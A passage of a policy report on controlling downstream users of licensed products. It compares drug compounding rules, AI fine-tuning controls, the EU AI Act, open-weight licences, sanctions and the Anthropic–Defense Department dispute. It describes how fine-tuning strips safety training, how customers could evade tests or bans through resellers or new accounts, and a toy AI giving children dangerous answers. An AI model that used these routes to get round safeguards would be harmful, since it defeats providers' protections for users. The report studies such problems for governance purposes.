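| Production standards | Pharmacy standards | Federal manufacturing standards, with some adjustments | Federal manufacturing standards |
| Routine FDA inspections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must report serious side effects to the FDA | No | Yes | Yes |

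A company can therefore make drugs in bulk without prescriptions if it accepts most of a manufacturer's duties, registers every year and pays a fee. Markwordt explains in slides for the FDA that drugs meeting neither section's conditions face all the ordinary requirements, including approval as a new drug. This default is sensible because a company gains no legal advantage by falling between the categories.

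Registration is voluntary, however. A bulk producer can still call itself a pharmacy, as NECC did, and hope that nobody checks its prescriptions.

### Who registered

Hospitals have mostly moved to the new category. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities* (2019) surveyed 601 hospitals, and 94% replied. Of those that bought compounded drugs in bulk from outside suppliers, 89% used only registered facilities, 9% used both registered and unregistered suppliers, and 2% used only unregistered ones. The hospitals reported their own suppliers, but the investigators checked the names against the FDA's register.

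Buyers probably deserve much of the credit. The FDA had written to hospitals urging them to use registered suppliers, and 92% of those surveyed rated registration as extremely important. After NECC, a hospital that bought from an unregistered company would have found it hard to defend the choice. The survey did not cover independent clinics, though, which had been among NECC's customers.

The category appealed much less to hospitals that compound drugs in bulk for their own use. Fewer than 2% had considered registering, and only one had done so. Experts told the investigators that meeting the standards could take an initial investment of \$3 million to \$10 million, which few hospitals would spend to keep supplying their own wards.

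The limits on the bulk ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use also discourage some commercial compounders from becoming such facilities. Wosińska and colleagues explain that a pharmacy may use the ingredients of any approved drug. A company that wants to sell weight-loss injections in volume therefore has a reason to remain a pharmacy.

FDA's *Registered Outsourcing Facilities* (2026) listed 98 facilities on 10 August, up from 73 in September 2018. The FDA had not yet inspected 40 of them, including two that registered in 2022. It says it waits to inspect a facility until production has started, so some of the 40 may not be selling anything. At 55 of the other 58, the latest inspection had ended with a written list of objectionable conditions. A buyer should therefore treat registration only as a sign that the FDA knows about a facility, and read the facility's inspection results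 before relying on it.

Nobody knows what share of bulk compounding now takes place in registered facilities. In a later survey, GAO found that states collected some data on the number of compounders but not on how much they produced. Section 503B has clearly worked for hospitals' outside suppliers, but there is little evidence that it has led companies to register when their customers do not ask about registration.

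### What fine-tuning changes

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine what it writes in response to a prompt. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning continues the training with someone else's examples. The maker of Tern Desk, the fictional dental assistant, might supply 5,000 conversations in which receptionists gave good answers. The training program would repeatedly compare the model's answers with the receptionists' and adjust the parameters slightly to bring the two closer.

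Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards because they are not in a separate part of the model that it leaves unchanged. Klyman cites research in which fine-tuning through an API removed a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even harmless data could weaken safeguards, though less than harmful data did. Tern Desk could therefore make its assistant less safe without meaning to. The provider's tests would still be accurate for the original model, but they would not cover the modified one that patients were using.

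### Controls on hosted fine-tuning

A provider that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can decide who may use it. In 2025, OpenAI released reinforcement fine-tuning, which scores a model's answers instead of showing it correct ones, and limited access to verified organisations. Verification gives the provider someone to hold responsible, but doesn't show what the organisation plans to teach the model.

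The provider can also screen the training data. OpenAI said in 2023 that it passed customers' examples through its moderation systems to detect unsafe material. Harmful data can pass such screening, so a clean result is weak evidence that the tuned model will be safe. Screening still stops careless customers and blatant abuse.

Testing the tuned model is more valuable, because it can catch unsafe answers whatever their cause. OpenAI's 2025 documentation described tests in 13 categories of harm and said the company would block a model that failed too often. The tests need to be large enough to detect problems reliably. NECC's own test of one sample from a contaminated lot found no contamination, but the FDA later found microbial growth in all 50 vials it examined.

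The provider should also compare the tuned model with the original. Suppose it sends both models the same 1,000 dangerous requests, and the original answers 5 while Tern Desk's version answers 40. If the limit is 50, Tern Desk's version passes, even though it is eight times as likely to give a dangerous answer. The provider should at least ask what was in the training data. It should also add questions that suit the product, such as what dose of painkiller a child can take after an extraction, since a general test may not include any. It needs to repeat the tests whenever Tern Desk trains the model again, because otherwise a customer could get a mild version approved and then change it.

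Once the tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor it like other API traffic and compare the results with the customer's earlier record. If classifiers flagged one in 10,000 of Tern Desk's answers before the tuning and one in 500 afterwards, the tuning is the likely cause. The provider could withdraw the tuned version and let the dentists go back to the original model, which would be much less disruptive than closing the account.

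Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can defeat safeguards. There seems to be no well-documented case of a commercial deployer fine-tuning a model through a hosted service to get round a usage policy, so that part of the comparison with NECC is an inference.

### Who becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

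- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could meet the last condition without any fine-tuning. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but normally still has to cooperate and supply information. It does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. As worded, this exemption applies whether or not the provider enforces the ban, so a provider could qualify with a disclaimer like Spokeo's. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest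 for uses such as recruitment.

For general-purpose models, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify what kind of modification creates a new model. The European Commission's guidelines say that a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They use the amount of computation as an indicator. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier has to use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

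Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Another company then fine-tunes all the parameters on 50 million tokens and goes through them three times, for a total of 150 million.

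| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The company has used one hundred-thousandth of the original computation. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many as it did. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original computation. This threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 4,600 times the computation this company used.

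The European Commission intends most fine-tuners to stay below the threshold, so that they can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Those that cross it have to document only their changes and the new training data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, Slaughter and May note, they take on the full duties for a systemic-risk model. Exempting most fine-tuners is reasonable for duties such as publishing a summary of training data, which would be a poor use of a small firm's time.

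The threshold is a poor safety test, though, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, while a large amount may only teach it Finnish. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of an AI system but not of a model. If such a company removed the safeguards from a companion app, it could stay below the threshold and, provided the app was not high-risk, also outside Article 25. Other parts of the Act or consumer law might still apply.

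A licensor writing its own rule could consider whether the altered product fails safety tests that the original passed, and whether many people use it. NECC would have met both conditions long before 2012. Under such a rule, a student whose tuned model has three users could be exempt, while a companion app with a million users would need its own approval.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and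 expected these to intensify after August 2026.

### Licences for open-weight models

The controls on hosted fine-tuning do not apply to open-weight models, so many developers of these models rely on a licence instead. In Klyman's sample, developers of open-weight models prohibited slightly more uses on average than other developers did (24.5 compared with 20). He suggests that one reason may be that a prohibition has fewer downsides for a developer who often cannot enforce it.

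Some of the restrictions concern safety and others protect the developer's business. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited uses that risked death or injury, including the operation of critical infrastructure and "heavy machinery". It did not define either term, so a company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot could have been in breach. Meta also banned using the model's output to train other models, but relaxed the ban for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Alibaba restricted use of one of its models by companies with more than 100 million users.

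Apart from the doubts about copyright, these licences are weak flow-down terms. Klyman cites an argument that Responsible AI Licenses, a widely used family with standard restrictions, do not require a licensee to enforce the restrictions against the people it passes the model to, and that the original developer cannot sue those people itself. Sites that host models could remove versions that break the terms, but they have struggled to police thousands of models with different licences. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because they worry about legal risk. A licence can also influence people who want to behave responsibly.

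The best-known breach since then involved people with little reason to fear a lawsuit. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had fine-tuned an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised and against its policy, which banned military uses. But the researchers had their own copy of the model, so Meta could not cut off their access.

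Because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, it has to consider likely modifications before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach "high" capability under its safety framework. Such a test covers only the training methods the developer knows about, and later methods may make the same model more capable. It is still much better evidence than testing only the original model, because it measures what a determined fine-tuner could produce.

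## Punishing breaches and keeping banned licensees out

Some licensees guess how the licensor will respond to a breach before they break the terms. The economist Gary Becker described the calculation behind such a decision in his 1968 work on crime. For a licensee that cares only about money, a breach is profitable when the gain (*G*) exceeds the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by what the licensee loses if detected (*L*), or *G* > *p* × *L*.

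The same condition helps explain why licensees look for gaps. A licensee that uses a gap may face no penalty beyond a new rule that closes it. *L* is then close to zero, so even a small gain makes the attempt worthwhile.

### What a deployer has to lose

Suppose a company runs a companion app for adults and is considering advertising it to teenagers without following its provider's child-safety rules. Doing so would add \$60,000 to its profit over a year. The provider has a 20% chance of finding out by the end of that year, and its only sanction is to close the account. If it did, the company would spend \$10,000 moving the app to another provider's model and lose \$30,000 of profit while the app was offline. The company's expected loss is 20% of \$40,000, or \$8,000, which is far less than its gain. The breach would be profitable even if the provider were certain to find out, because the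 full \$40,000 loss is still smaller than the gain.

The table also includes other sanctions. Under its assumptions, a ban by every major provider would force the company to close, costing its owners \$450,000 in future profit.

| Sanction | Loss on detection | Expected loss at a 20% chance | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closing the account | \$40,000 | \$8,000 | No chance is enough |
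| Closing it and keeping a \$100,000 deposit | \$140,000 | \$28,000 | 43% |
| Closing it and collecting a \$300,000 fine | \$340,000 | \$68,000 | 18% |
| The same fine, when the company has only \$50,000 | \$90,000 | \$18,000 | 67% |
| A ban on the owners by every provider | \$450,000 | \$90,000 | 13% |
| The same ban, when the owners have an even chance of evading it | \$245,000 | \$49,000 | 24% |

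With a deposit, the provider already holds the money. But the deposit would have to be \$260,000 to deter this company at a 20% chance of detection, and at 8% interest that would cost an honest developer about \$21,000 a year. With a fine, the provider can collect only what the company is able to pay. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are out of proportion to the likely loss, so a private provider might not be able to collect a large fine. A ban on the owners doesn't harm honest companies unless the provider makes a mistake, but it works only if providers recognise the owners when they come back.

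Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect in this calculation as doubling the loss. Improving detection is usually better, because heavier penalties also fall on anyone the provider wrongly accuses.

Many companies that could profit from a breach will not commit one, because they have scruples or fear bad publicity. The calculation also assumes that breaches are deliberate, but some result from carelessness.

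### ChoicePoint's second lapse

The data broker ChoicePoint agreed to pay \$15 million in 2006 after selling personal data to people posing as legitimate subscribers. A court order also required it to run a comprehensive security programme. In April 2008, according to the FTC, ChoicePoint turned off an important tool for monitoring access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. During that time an unknown person searched the database for 30 days, compromising the data of 13,750 people.

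The FTC alleged that this violated the 2006 order. ChoicePoint settled in October 2009 without admitting a violation, paying \$275,000 and agreeing to report every two months for two years on how it protected the database. The payment was \$20 per person affected, compared with about \$92 in 2006, although a company that breaks an order might expect to pay more the second time.

The FTC had reasons to be lenient. ChoicePoint had reported the matter itself, and a heavy fine might have discouraged other companies from reporting their own lapses. ChoicePoint also got no obvious benefit from leaving the tool off, so a larger penalty in 2006 might not have prevented the lapse. Frequent reports are a better remedy for this kind of failure. The original order required an outside assessment only every other year, so a tool could have been off for most of two years before an assessor looked. A company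 that has to describe its safeguards every two months is more likely to check that they are running.

The FTC could at least find ChoicePoint again, because the company had a valuable business, which the publisher Reed Elsevier had bought by then, and would not dissolve itself to avoid an order. Many smaller licensees have much less to lose by dissolving.

### Security firms that dissolve and return

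British regulators call a company a phoenix if its owners dissolve it, often leaving debts or a bad record behind, and carry on the same business through a new one. The Home Office cited phoenix companies as a reason not to exempt small firms from its proposed licence for security businesses. At present, guards need a licence from the Security Industry Authority (SIA), but the companies that supply them do not.

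The SIA runs an approval scheme for companies, but it is voluntary, and a firm that loses its approval can keep trading. In the year to 5 April 2025, the SIA issued 440 improvement notices to approved contractors and withdrew approval from 19 businesses (SIA, 2025). It also sent improvement notices to 15 businesses for supplying unlicensed guards and prosecuted one company for that offence. Most of the 15 may have complied, in which case prosecuting them would have achieved little. But a firm tempted to save money with unlicensed guards can expect that, if it is caught, it will probably get an improvement notice before it faces prosecution.

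Professional Security's *Business licensing in house consultation* quotes the Home Office's view that the SIA lacks "the appropriate tools" to act against firms. It also recounts the Manchester Arena inquiry's findings that one security company at the venue had deployed unlicensed people, and another had licensed none of its staff because it mistakenly believed it was an in-house employer.

Under the present law, the SIA can punish an owner who runs a bad firm by revoking their personal licence. Parallel Parliament's *Security Guards* explains that a contractor's partners, directors, managers and supervisors must all hold SIA licences. However, a director who closes the firm before the SIA acts can open another with a clean record, and one who has lost a licence can put a relative's name on the company's documents.

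A business licence would let the SIA compare a new firm's owners, address, staff and clients with those of a firm that had just dissolved. The licence would have to cover the owners as well as the company, because otherwise a phoenix company could apply for a new one with a clean record. The inquiry concluded that the SIA does not have enough oversight to ensure that companies are "fit and proper", according to the Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation*. The Home Office's *Licensing of contractors who carry out security services and in-house CCTV operators* shows that the department was still analysing responses to its consultation in June 2026.

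There seems to be no published study of what the owners of British security firms or American pharmacies do after they lose a licence. Such a study would be difficult, because an owner who has left the trade and one who has returned under a cousin's name both disappear from the regulator's records. The SIA says advice has proved the most effective way to get guards to display their licences, but it does not record the advice when a guard complies, so nobody can check the claim.

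Revoking a licence can protect the public even if the licensee doesn't reform, provided that other businesses refuse to deal with them. An American pharmacy that loses its federal registration has trouble buying opioids, because distributors must check that each customer is registered. But a British security guard who loses his licence can still take many in-house jobs.

A banned AI deployer can return even more easily than a banned security firm. In PIRG's sign-up test, most providers asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and the proxy networks that resell Claude replaced the accounts Anthropic closed. A provider can ban the people behind an account only if it knows who they are, so it has good reason to verify their identities before there is any trouble.

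### FoloToy and the suspended bear

The best-known sanction against an AI deployer concerns Kumma, a \$99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for PIRG in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it also described sexual practices in detail, including some it brought up itself. The researchers had introduced the subject of sex, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions.

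FoloToy also let owners choose a different model from a menu on its website. Kumma was running a model from another developer, Mistral, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The bear could therefore keep talking even if OpenAI cut FoloToy off.

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, according to Futurism, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its policies forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI also said that it monitors developers and enforces these rules, but the publicly known order of events suggests that it acted because of PIRG's report.

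FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Its menu now offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had just released. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over. Despite the headline, the article says only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing access again, and neither company answered questions about it.

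In March 2026 PIRG found that FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore gives several possible explanations. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not use, or it may have opened a new account under another name. It may have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no account, but GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so the label would still have been wrong. It may also have bought access from a reseller, in which case OpenAI could truthfully say that it had revoked FoloToy's own access.

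Outsiders cannot tell which of these is right. A model's name on a menu doesn't prove that the toy is running that model, and a tester who talks to the bear hears only its answers. FoloToy, OpenAI and any reseller between them hold the useful records, and OpenAI declined to clarify. It is also unclear whether OpenAI restored access in November, since its later statement suggests that it did not. A test purchase like the one that could trace Alilo's rabbit would also help, but only OpenAI can search its own logs.

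Kumma had improved by the time of PIRG's 2026 report, which tested seven AI toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo's talking rabbit gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after the first test. There is no public sign that any provider had suspended Alilo.

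Two toys are too few to show whether suspension works better than bad publicity alone. Both companies had bad publicity and only FoloToy is known to have lost its access, but the publicity about Kumma was also much greater, and FoloToy lost at least a week of sales and may have changed models.

Retailers and state governments have since imposed much broader sanctions. Coleman (2026), in *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season*, reports that Amazon removed several AI toys made by Alilo and at least five other brands from its American site. New York has adopted a five-year pause on AI toys, and California a four-year moratorium on those for children under 16. A general ban is harder to evade than a ban on one company, because a toymaker can't get around it by opening a new account. But it gives toymakers little reward for improving their products, and some may try relabelling them instead.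 Child-safety groups found many Amazon listings that promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice. A seller might use the higher figure to argue that California's law does not cover its toy.

### The sanctions open to a provider

OpenAI chose suspension for FoloToy, but a provider has milder and harsher options.

| Sanction | Where it is most useful | Main weakness |
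|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first or careless breach | Lets a dishonest customer hide the evidence |
| Throttling | Unexplained volume | Does little when a few requests can cause harm |
| Suspension | Danger while staff investigate | Can badly damage an honest business within days |
| Termination | Deliberate or repeated breach | The customer can switch models or return under a new name |
| Lawsuit | Large losses and a defendant with money | Slow, expensive and legally uncertain |
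| Sharing names with rivals | Fraud or serious danger | One provider's mistake can shut a customer out everywhere |

A warning may be enough for a developer who missed a rule, especially if the provider names the clause and sets a date for fixing the problem. Throttling suits a customer like Tern Desk, whose requested volume does not match its business, because the dentists can still use the assistant while the provider asks questions. Warnings and throttling are both inadequate when an agent is attacking a hospital.

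Lawsuits are the least tested option. Henderson and Lemley had found none over a usage policy by 2024. Delay also weakens the threat of a lawsuit. The mobile carriers' fight over location data is still going eight years after the misuse became public. A company that values next year's money at 10% less than this year's would treat a \$300,000 judgment eight years away as worth about \$129,000 today.

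Termination hurts a customer less when the model is easy to replace. In the earlier calculation, the company lost \$40,000 because moving its app took time. If it already used a router that offered several models, it might change one setting and lose almost nothing. Termination should therefore deter most where access is scarce, as in the vetted cybersecurity programmes. A researcher whose approval rests on years of published work has more to lose than someone who has just opened an account.

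### Cutting off a large customer

Providers also lose revenue when they close accounts. Closing one that spends \$50 a month loses the provider \$600 a year in sales, while closing one that spends \$5 million a year could also lose a salesperson their bonus. A provider could reduce the pressure to keep large accounts open by leaving the decision to staff who have no sales targets. It could also publish how many accounts it warns, suspends and closes at each level of spending. The SIA released its figures in answer to a freedom of information request, but private AI companies don't have to answer such requests from the public.

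In August 2026, OpenAI acted against a large customer, the coding tool Cursor, after SpaceX bought it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would end Cursor's contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI argued that it could not trust the new owner, but did not accuse Cursor of a breach. It cited a contract with OpenAI that Twitter had broken after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

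This resembles the case for licensing the owners of British security firms. The account, the product and many of the staff were the same, but OpenAI treated the change of control as a reason to reconsider the permission, which its contract allowed for a limited time after a sale. Such a clause would be useful in other contracts, since a banned company could otherwise regain access by buying a customer in good standing.

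But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the decision, because it sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive weapon. A provider may thus be too lenient with a customer that brings in money and too harsh with one that competes with it. The evidence about xAI is relevant whatever OpenAI's motive, but an outside reviewer would make the decision easier to trust.

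The practical effect was also limited. Cursor already offered xAI's Grok 4.5 on every plan, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports. Cursor's users could keep using supported OpenAI models through their own API keys, according to IDC. OpenAI acknowledged that developers would be most affected and gave them 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

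### Appeals and shared bans

Most customers are in a weaker position than SpaceX. If a provider wrongly suspends Tern Desk, 12 dental practices lose their booking assistant, and Tern Desk may lose the practices as customers before anyone reads its appeal. The provider should give a reason specific enough for Tern Desk to answer, and someone who did not make the original decision should review the suspension by a fixed date. Unless there is immediate danger, the provider could leave the service running at its existing volume until then. FoloToy's suspension would also have been easier to assess if OpenAI had announced what FoloToy had to do to regain access.

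The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often a provider closes accounts by mistake. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts, 200 customers appeal and 25 win. At least 25 closures were mistakes, but some innocent customers will have moved to a competitor because that was quicker than appealing. The provider could get a better estimate by asking a second team to review a random sample of closures, including those nobody challenged.

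If providers shared the names of banned deployers, a deployer banned by one could not simply move to another, but mistakes would be much more damaging. The providers would in effect be running a credit bureau for developers, and they would need some of the same duties. They should tell people when they add them to the list, let them dispute entries and remove old entries after a few years. Antitrust law may also treat an agreement among competitors not to serve somebody as a boycott. It would be safer for each provider to share what it found, such as the clause the customer broke and the identity it had verified, and let the others decide for themselves whether to serve that customer.

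Even this would not stop the customer from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The providers could reasonably start with fraud and attacks on computer systems, where they already exchange technical indicators and where letting someone return does the most harm. A developer who forgot to add an age warning should not be put on the same list.

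## Applying limits to government customers

Closing an account can hurt a toymaker, but a government customer has two responses that few toymakers have. It can get what it wants from an intermediary that the limits do not cover, as American agencies have done by buying personal data from brokers. It can also use its other powers to punish a licensor that holds to its terms. Anthropic accuses the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, of doing this.

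### Buying data that might need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a mobile carrier hand over a week of a customer's past locations. Many phone apps collect similar and often more precise location data, which brokers sell. Several federal agencies have bought this data without a warrant.

Agencies that buy this data argue that *Carpenter* was about data the government compels a company to hand over. A broker sells willingly, they say, so an agency that pays the market price is only doing what a hedge fund or a foreign government could do. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a January 2021 memo to Congress, saying it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. It also said its staff had searched American phone locations five times in two and a half years.

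The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also has a gap that helps brokers. It generally forbids phone and internet companies to volunteer customers' records to a government body, but lets them give anyone else records other than the contents of messages. A broker can therefore buy records that the company could not have volunteered to the police, and sell them to the police. Other laws may restrict the company's sale to the broker, as they did for the mobile carriers.

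The weak point in the agencies' argument is that the Court in *Carpenter* was worried about how much a location history reveals, and it reveals just as much after a purchase. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence recognised this in a report that the government released in 2023. It concluded that data for sale now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel also thought the data was valuable for intelligence work. It recommended that agencies catalogue what they buy, which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

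The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when using phone location data they had bought. They had started using the data before completing the required privacy assessments, and some staff shared accounts and passwords, which made it hard to tell who had run a search. The report also mentions an allegation that one employee had tracked colleagues. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until its assessment was approved, and ICE refused. This review came years after the agencies began using the data, whereas a judge considering a warrant would have asked the reason for a search before it was run.

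Flight records are a more recent case. The Airlines Reporting Corporation, which major airlines own, processes payments for tickets sold by travel agencies. It also sold government agencies access to a database of more than a billion of these records, including passengers' names, itineraries and payment details. Customs and Border Protection wanted the data to find people's domestic flights, according to contract documents that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025. Under the contract, the agency could not name the company as its source unless a court forced it to. A flow-down term normally protects the licensor's limits, but this one hid the sale from passengers who might have objected. After pressure from members of Congress, the company said in November 2025 that it would end the programme.

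That closed one source, but agencies could still look for another. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for many such purchases. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Intelligence agencies adopted a framework in 2024 that added safeguards for sensitive purchased data but did not require a warrant. Montana went further in 2025, becoming the first state to restrict its own police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

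### The terms for defence work

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department began using versions called Claude Gov in March 2025, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack a target without a person deciding.

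These terms did not worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to \$200 million. That autumn they began negotiating over a new platform, and the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

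Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection might disappear with a better model. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. His example, in a public statement on 26 February 2026, was the purchase of Americans' data without a warrant. One location record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them with browsing histories to produce a profile of almost anyone.

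An "all lawful uses" term and a ban on mass surveillance therefore differ most over brokered data. If the agencies are right about *Carpenter*, buying the data is lawful, and asking a model to analyse it probably is too. An AI contract that permits all lawful uses would then have the same gap as surveillance law.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. After criticism, it published amended wording that prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Naming this data is clearly better than referring generally to the law. But the word "intentional" gives an agency more room, since it could say it was looking for foreigners and collected Americans' records incidentally.

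### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the product is dangerous, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

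Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation, and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can take its business elsewhere. That would have cost Anthropic at most about \$100 million a year, half the value of the two-year agreement. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the FDA. The estimate is Anthropic's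 own, and a court suspended the measures before anyone could test it. Even a much smaller loss would give other providers a strong reason to accept whatever terms a government proposed.

### Who should set the limits

The department argues that soldiers and elected officials are accountable for military decisions, and a software company is not. Congress passes surveillance laws, courts interpret them and voters can remove the president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be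 sure the technology will work. If five suppliers each defined surveillance differently, an officer would need to know which company's model was running before giving an order.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that in an emergency the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two prohibitions. If they did propose this, it was a bad procedure, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company's approval. A contract could define the emergency in advance, let the officer act, and have somebody with a security clearance review the decision afterwards.

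Anthropic answered that it claimed no role in military decisions. Amodei said that the department makes those decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, a provider is like any manufacturer that says what its product is not fit for, and the customer's remedy is to buy a different product.

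The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, and nobody in the litigation denied that it could choose another supplier. The argument is a much weaker reason for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its payroll office. It also assumes that the law already reflects a democratic choice, but agencies decided for themselves that they didn't need a warrant to buy brokered data, and Congress has had trouble either approving or stopping the practice.

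### Two statutes and two rulings

The department used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The statutes' definitions of supply-chain risk look similar but differ in a few words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
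| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. It had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

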